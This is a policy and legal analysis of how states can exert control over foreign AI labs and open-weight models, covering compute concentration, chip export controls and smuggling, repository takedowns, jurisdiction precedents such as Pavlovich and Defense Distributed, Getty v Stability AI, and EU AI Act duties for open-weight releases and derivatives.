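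Once a model has been trained, controlling the machines that trained it no longer gives a state any hold on it, because the model is a file that can be copied elsewhere. Z.AI designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fill 3 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy to another country in 40 minutes.

Unlike training, inference requires chips for every answer. If the cloud company closes the lab's account, the service stops until the lab finds chips elsewhere. A state with power over the cloud company can therefore act a year after release, when it knows what the model does and who has complained.

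Control over compute gives a state less power over a lab than it seems to. Z.AI's GLM-5.4, released in November, has 750 billion parameters, and a single server with eight H200 chips has enough memory to run it. A lab could serve a few customers from almost anywhere. Inference is also easier than training to divide among small sites or move to older chips. But a lab needs thousands of chips to serve millions of people, so a state's real control is over how widely the lab offers the model.

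Control over training compute can matter for longer if the lab keeps making new models. Moonshot has to find a large cluster of chips for each major release, so losing access hurts it repeatedly. That is useful to a government that wants to slow a competitor, but the Italian regulator wants to change a model that already exists, and only control over inference compute can help with that.

Even then, if Italian law let the regulator order internet providers to block the lab's own site, it might need the cloud company only to stop Italians from reaching the model through other companies' apps. Blocking the site would not cut off access through those apps.

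### Which states have this power?

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) compares countries by how much AI compute is on their territory, whose companies own it, and whose chips it uses, which correspond closely to the three kinds of control. It surveys nine American, Chinese and European cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these companies had 132 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) with AI chips, spread across 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had chips suited to training. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

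This count makes compute look more evenly spread than it is, with 26 regions in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU, because regions differ enormously in size. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the EU less than 5%. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's data, puts China's share at 15%. The Carnegie paper found no major known concentration of working AI chips in Italy, South Korea or Australia. The Italian and Korean regulators that acted against DeepSeek therefore have little AI compute within their borders to switch off.

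Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of this compute is outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the country. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total value. Chinese companies operated 5% by value. The data stop in 2024 and are patchy, particularly for China. The researchers could not identify an operator for more than a third of the value, so the American share may be higher than 48%.

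If a country needs both the data centres and the companies that run them to control compute, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify by Hawkins and colleagues' count. Smaller local providers, which the survey left out, might add a few more. The EU is trying to increase its share. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, which sets stricter requirements for European ownership for more sensitive work. That would protect European governments from US orders, but it would not give them power over a foreign lab that rents compute from somebody else.

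Only the United States has extensive control over domestic compute, cloud companies and the supply of chips. China has a lot of domestic compute and its own cloud companies, and is developing its own chips. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, and the Netherlands, whose company ASML builds machines needed to make them, could restrict the supply but host little AI compute. Malaysia can act against compute inside its borders. Most other states, including Canada and Italy, have to rely on orders to cloud companies that do business there, which work only against labs that rent from those companies. These states have no such power over a lab like DeepSeek, which runs its service in China.

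### Denying chips to whole countries

Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a way to spread this power in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set standards for AI and certify countries that enforce them, without certifying individual labs. Countries that joined would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to them. Similarly, American authorities can restrict airlines from countries whose safety oversight falls short of international standards.

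The plan's appeal is that each lab would answer to its own government. Italy would no longer need leverage over the Indian lab, because India would have to enforce the common standards or lose its supply of chips. The Anthropic case suggests how quickly a home government can act. But the plan would help only with matters the standards covered, and countries might agree on dangerous weapons research long before they agreed on copyright or what a chatbot may say about politicians.

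The penalty would also be harsh, because hospitals and universities in an uncertified country would lose access to new chips if their government failed to control one lab. And the plan works only if the countries that control the chips join and keep enforcing it even when it costs them sales. The United States eased its controls on the H200 in January and tightened those on remote access in November, so a government considering membership could reasonably doubt that American policy would stay the same.

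The most common objection to all these controls is that labs will find other suppliers, and many have. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's AI compute. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Chinese labs can also buy chips from Huawei.

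Using controls on compute may speed up foreign labs' move away from American providers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argued that easy access to American compute keeps foreign developers dependent on it and gives them less reason to build alternatives. When a cloud company cuts off a lab at a regulator's request, every other foreign lab has a reason to rent elsewhere. Heim and colleagues accepted that unless many countries adopted their scheme, AI work would move to those with looser rules.

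Moonshot expects to need twice as long between releases without its overseas compute, so Huawei's chips and smuggled ones are evidently still too expensive, scarce or slow to replace it fully. For now the controls can seriously delay a lab that trains very large models. They are less likely to keep an existing model offline, since a lab can run it on the slower chips that other suppliers already sell.

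## What can still be enforced once the model weights are public?

Once a lab publishes its weights, anyone with enough storage can keep a copy, and the lab can't recall those copies even if ordered to. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, ten days before Italy's Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. If the Garante had also ordered DeepSeek to delete the model, DeepSeek could have complied fully and Italians could still have downloaded R1 from someone else.

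The files for DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters, take up about 690 gigabytes and fit on an external hard drive. A 100-megabit home connection can download them in about 15 hours. Within about a week of the release, developers had put more than 500 derivatives (compressed or retrained versions) on Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, the platform's chief executive, said people had downloaded the derivatives 2.5 million times, five times as often as the original. Alibaba counted over 100,000 derivatives of its older Qwen models in early 2025. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone copy, change and sell R1, so the company has no contractual right to make users stop.

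A state can still give orders to anyone who holds or offers a copy of the weights, but each order achieves less than an order against a lab that keeps its weights private.

| Stage | Whom an order can bind | What it can achieve | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | The lab | Before release, keep the weights private; afterwards, stop new versions | Every copy already downloaded |
| Hosting by others | The repository | Remove the files from the place where most people look | Copies on other repositories and private machines |
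| Commercial service | The company that runs or sells the copy | Stop the service or change its outputs | Other companies' services |
| Private use | The user | Punish the user or seize the copy | Everyone else's copies |

Much depends on what the state objects to. The Garante's concern about data stored in China does not apply to a copy of R1 on a laptop in Turin, or to one that Microsoft runs for European customers. If the objection is that a lab trained its model on unlawfully collected data, or that the model readily produces abusive images, it applies to the copies too.

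### Suing a lab that only posts files

A lab that publishes weights but sells nothing in a state has a better defence against jurisdiction there than one that runs a chatbot. The closest precedent concerns DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from film DVDs. Matthew Pavlovich, then a student in Indiana, led a project to make DVDs play on Linux computers, and DeCSS appeared on the project's website in October 1999. The association that licensed the encryption sued him in California for misusing trade secrets. He had moved to Texas by then, and had no business, property or bank account in California.

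In *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the state had no jurisdiction over Pavlovich. The project's website was a single page with no interactive features, and nothing showed that any Californian had visited it. Pavlovich knew that the program might harm the film industry, but the majority held that this was not enough without evidence that he had targeted California. Otherwise, it reasoned, a student in Australia who shared backup software with classmates could be sued in California. The dissenters argued that Pavlovich's project had set out to defeat the protection used by whole industries that he knew were centred in California.

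Weights on a public website are equally available to everyone. *Briskin*, the Shopify ruling, helps a claimant less with downloadable weights than with a chatbot, because the lab takes nothing from the downloader's device and may not know where the device is. But a foreign lab can't rely on *Pavlovich* as safely as an American student could. Many labs that publish weights also sell API access to Americans or register US trademarks, and those contacts count under Rule 4(k)(2). Uploading the files to an American repository is itself a contact. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that a court in Connecticut had jurisdiction over a woman in Canada who had taken confidential files from her employer's Connecticut server. A claimant could make a similar argument about a lab that chose to store its weights with an American company.

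The *Pavlovich* majority also noted that the association could sue in Indiana or Texas, and left open how it would have ruled if the association had been unable to sue anywhere else. A studio with a claim against a lab in Hangzhou might argue that it has nowhere else to sue, although the lab would reply that the studio could sue in China.

Winning on jurisdiction would not have helped the association much. EFF, an American digital rights group, reports that thousands of people published DeCSS in the autumn of 1999, and the complaint described sites in at least 11 states and 11 countries. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an injunction against another defendant, Andrew Bunner, because the program had spread so widely that the encryption was probably no longer secret. A lab whose own weights leaked would have the same difficulty if it sued over trade secrets. Copyright and privacy claims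 survive publication, but the claimant still has to find someone worth suing.

### What repositories remove

Model files are much harder to distribute than DeCSS, which was short enough to print on a T-shirt. Somebody has to pay for storage and bandwidth, so most people get weights from a few large repositories. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris, so it is within reach of American and French courts. Civitai, which specialises in image models, is also American. Alibaba's ModelScope is in China, where a European order would have no more force against it than against DeepSeek.

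According to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, a copyright owner can email Hugging Face to request removal, and the user can object. The owner then has 14 US business days to go to court, or the files may return. Hugging Face publishes the requests it receives, according to its *HF Legal*. Its log, *takedown-notices*, includes 2022 requests from two AI companies, Stability AI and NovelAI, whose image model had leaked the month before.

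Developers have little control over a model after its weights are released, as the case of Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows. In October 2022 Runway, which had worked on Stability's image model Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability asked for its removal, calling it leaked property, and then withdrew the request. Runway deleted its own copy in August 2024, but other users re-uploaded the same files under a different account name.

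Hugging Face has also removed models for reasons other than copyright. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that one of its co-founders took down a model that imitated the Chinese president's voice. The co-founder said that using the model for "political purposes" broke the terms of the software behind it, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules. Similar models of President Biden stayed up. China already blocked Hugging Face, so the company had no market there to protect, and the removal seems to have been discretionary.

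These removals followed requests, not court orders, and they leave little doubt that a repository's operator can delete a file when it chooses to. Keeping the file off the internet is harder. Payment companies pressed Civitai to ban models that imitate real people, many of which users had used to make pornography without the subjects' consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face removed only some of the models on a list a journalist sent it, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

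An order has more effect on the parts of a repository that run models than on the files it stores, because deleting a file affects only future downloads. Hugging Face's Spaces let people use a model in a web browser without downloading it, so closing a Space takes the tool away from everyone who lacks the hardware or skill to run the model at home. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a test in which the non-profit AI Forensics gave the most popular image-editing Spaces of June 2026 an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for a topless version. Seven of the nine Spaces produced one.

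It is less clear who should be held responsible for a Space. In July 2026 Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face what role the platform, the person who runs the Space, the model's developer and any other service provider each play in preventing misuse. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the European Commission was examining the same findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. If the developer has no presence in the state and the operator is anonymous, a regulator will probably turn to the platform because it is the only one of the three with a known address.

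A repository can also restrict a file by country. Civitai went further and blocked all British users in July 2025 because of the Online Safety Act, but they can still get many of the same models elsewhere.

### Gun files and the First Amendment

If a foreign court orders an American repository to remove weights, the repository may argue at home that publishing them is protected speech. The leading recent case on published code concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told the company to stop publishing the files for use by New Jersey residents. It took them off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. In November, New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to anyone in the state who lacked a manufacturer's licence.

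Defense Distributed's gun design files have been online again since 2020, but the company now refuses everyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. A publisher can therefore obey a local rule without withdrawing a file everywhere. The restriction works less well on files already in circulation. The federal government made the company take down its first gun design in 2013, but people had already downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days.

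The company sued the attorney general in a Texas court and won a ruling that Texas courts had jurisdiction over the claim, because the letter had tried to stop a Texan business from publishing. The case later moved to New Jersey. A foreign regulator that sends Hugging Face a similar letter is better protected from a lawsuit in America, since it can claim the immunity that Ofcom relied on when 4chan sued it.

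In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit federal appeals court rejected the company's argument that all computer code is protected speech. It held that the First Amendment covers code only if the law restricts an expressive use of it, and that the company had not described its files well enough to show this. Other appeals courts had given code more protection. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, the version that programmers read and write, because they use it to exchange ideas. The Second Circuit accepted in 2001 that DeCSS could convey information to programmers, but still upheld an order against posting it because the law regulated what the program did.

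Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. They are billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program, and most people download them to run the model. A lab could answer that researchers study weights, compare them and publish modified versions to demonstrate their findings. The Third Circuit's test might protect that use but give no defence to a company that only sells the model's answers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improves technology companies' chances of protection, but only if judges find their code expressive enough.

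The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". If the Court holds that it does, American repositories would have a stronger reason to refuse foreign orders, and American courts a stronger reason not to enforce them.

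### Are weights trained abroad an unlawful copy?

An order to remove a model on copyright grounds is much easier to get if the weights themselves infringe copyright. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, tried to prove in England that Stability AI's weights did. Stability is an English company, so personal jurisdiction was not in dispute. The difficulty was where it had trained the model. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that early versions were trained on Amazon's computers outside the UK, and that Stability released the model through sites such as Hugging Face.

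Getty dropped its training claim, and also dropped its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Its remaining argument relied on rules about importing pirated goods. English law prohibits importing an "infringing copy" other than for private and domestic use, or dealing in one commercially, if the importer or dealer knows or has reason to believe that it is one. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion does not store its photographs, but argued that making the weights in the UK would have involved copying the photographs.

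On 4 November 2025, in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" need not be a physical object, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains. She also found that offering the weights for download amounted to importation once people in the UK downloaded them, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained the work. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Getty won only on trademark infringement, over a few old images that reproduced its watermarks.

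In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge allowed Getty to appeal, finding that its case had "a real prospect of success". The Court of Appeal is due to hear the appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

A win for Getty would matter most for labs that English courts can't reach. A British advertising agency that downloads an infringing model for its work would be importing it, and after a judgment that the model infringes, the agency could hardly claim it had no reason to know. Getty could then seek injunctions against the agency and other British businesses, wherever the lab was. People who download the model for private and domestic use would not be liable for importing it. If Getty loses, a foreign lab can train on British photographs abroad and let British companies use the resulting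 model, as long as it doesn't store or reproduce the photographs.

That condition may help some claimants. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics because simple prompts could make the models reproduce them. Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025) contrasts this ruling with the English one in Getty's case. Getty had conceded that the model stored none of its images, so a claimant who can get a model to reproduce a text almost word for word might do better, even in England.

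Getty had also asked for an injunction extending to Stable Diffusion itself, according to CMS' *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. In settling the final order, the judge saw no need for a formal warning that disobedience could be punished, partly because the relevant versions "have now been retired". Retiring a model from Stability's own service does not affect copies that other people run.

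### Companies that build on a copy

The EU's AI Act imposes fewer duties on labs that publish their weights. A foreign lab doesn't have to appoint an EU representative if the model's licence lets anyone use, change and distribute it, and if the weights and information about the model's architecture and use are public. The lab also doesn't have to draw up the usual technical documentation, though it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Without a representative, the Commission has no local contact for some of the models that are hardest to withdraw, although a representative couldn't recall copies anyway.

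The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies the parameters that a model uses at each step by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. For V3, the model behind R1, that gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek's V3 was at about a third of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, so the company probably did not need a representative for it under the Act. But the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and larger open-weight models may exceed the threshold on their own.

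A company that changes a published model rarely takes on the lab's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, so a company could use over 900,000 chip-hours, worth nearly $2 million at the price DeepSeek assumed, before it became responsible for the whole model. Almost none of the 500 early derivatives of R1 can have come close to that amount.

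A different rule applies if the lab does not offer its model in the EU. Tencent, a Chinese technology group, has released models under a licence that does not cover the EU, the UK or South Korea. Under the guidelines, if a lab clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans counts as the model's provider. The Commission can then pursue that company for the duties that the lab avoided.

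Even a company that leaves the model unchanged has duties for its own product. It must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and from December 2027 it will have to meet stricter requirements if it uses the model for purposes such as screening job applicants. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also prohibited offering an app that undresses people in photographs, regardless of who trained the model.

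Data protection law may also make a business answer for the lab's conduct. The European Data Protection Board advised in December 2024 that a company using someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it on unlawfully processed personal data. If the developer did, and the model still contains personal data, using it may be unlawful too. An authority that can't make a lab in Hangzhou retrain its model could therefore order a bank in Milan to stop using it. The bank has offices, money and a licence to lose, so it would almost certainly obey. But it may know nothing about how the lab collected the training data, and would have to defend the lab's choices or stop using the model.

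### Private copies

Once someone has downloaded a model, they can run it at home without a host, payment firm or internet connection. The full version of R1 requires expensive hardware, but DeepSeek also released smaller models trained on R1's answers. The smallest takes up about 3 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. Early versions of Stable Diffusion are only slightly larger and run on a gaming computer.

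A state has personal jurisdiction over residents who have downloaded the weights and can seize their machines, so it has every legal power over them that it lacks over a foreign lab. But it usually doesn't know who has a copy, and searching homes for a file that is mostly harmless would be disproportionate to almost any breach of copyright or privacy law. Governments have reserved criminal penalties for the worst cases. In 2025 the UK government proposed up to five years in prison for possessing an AI tool optimised to create images of child sexual abuse. The police would generally find such a tool only after seizing a suspect's computer for some other reason.
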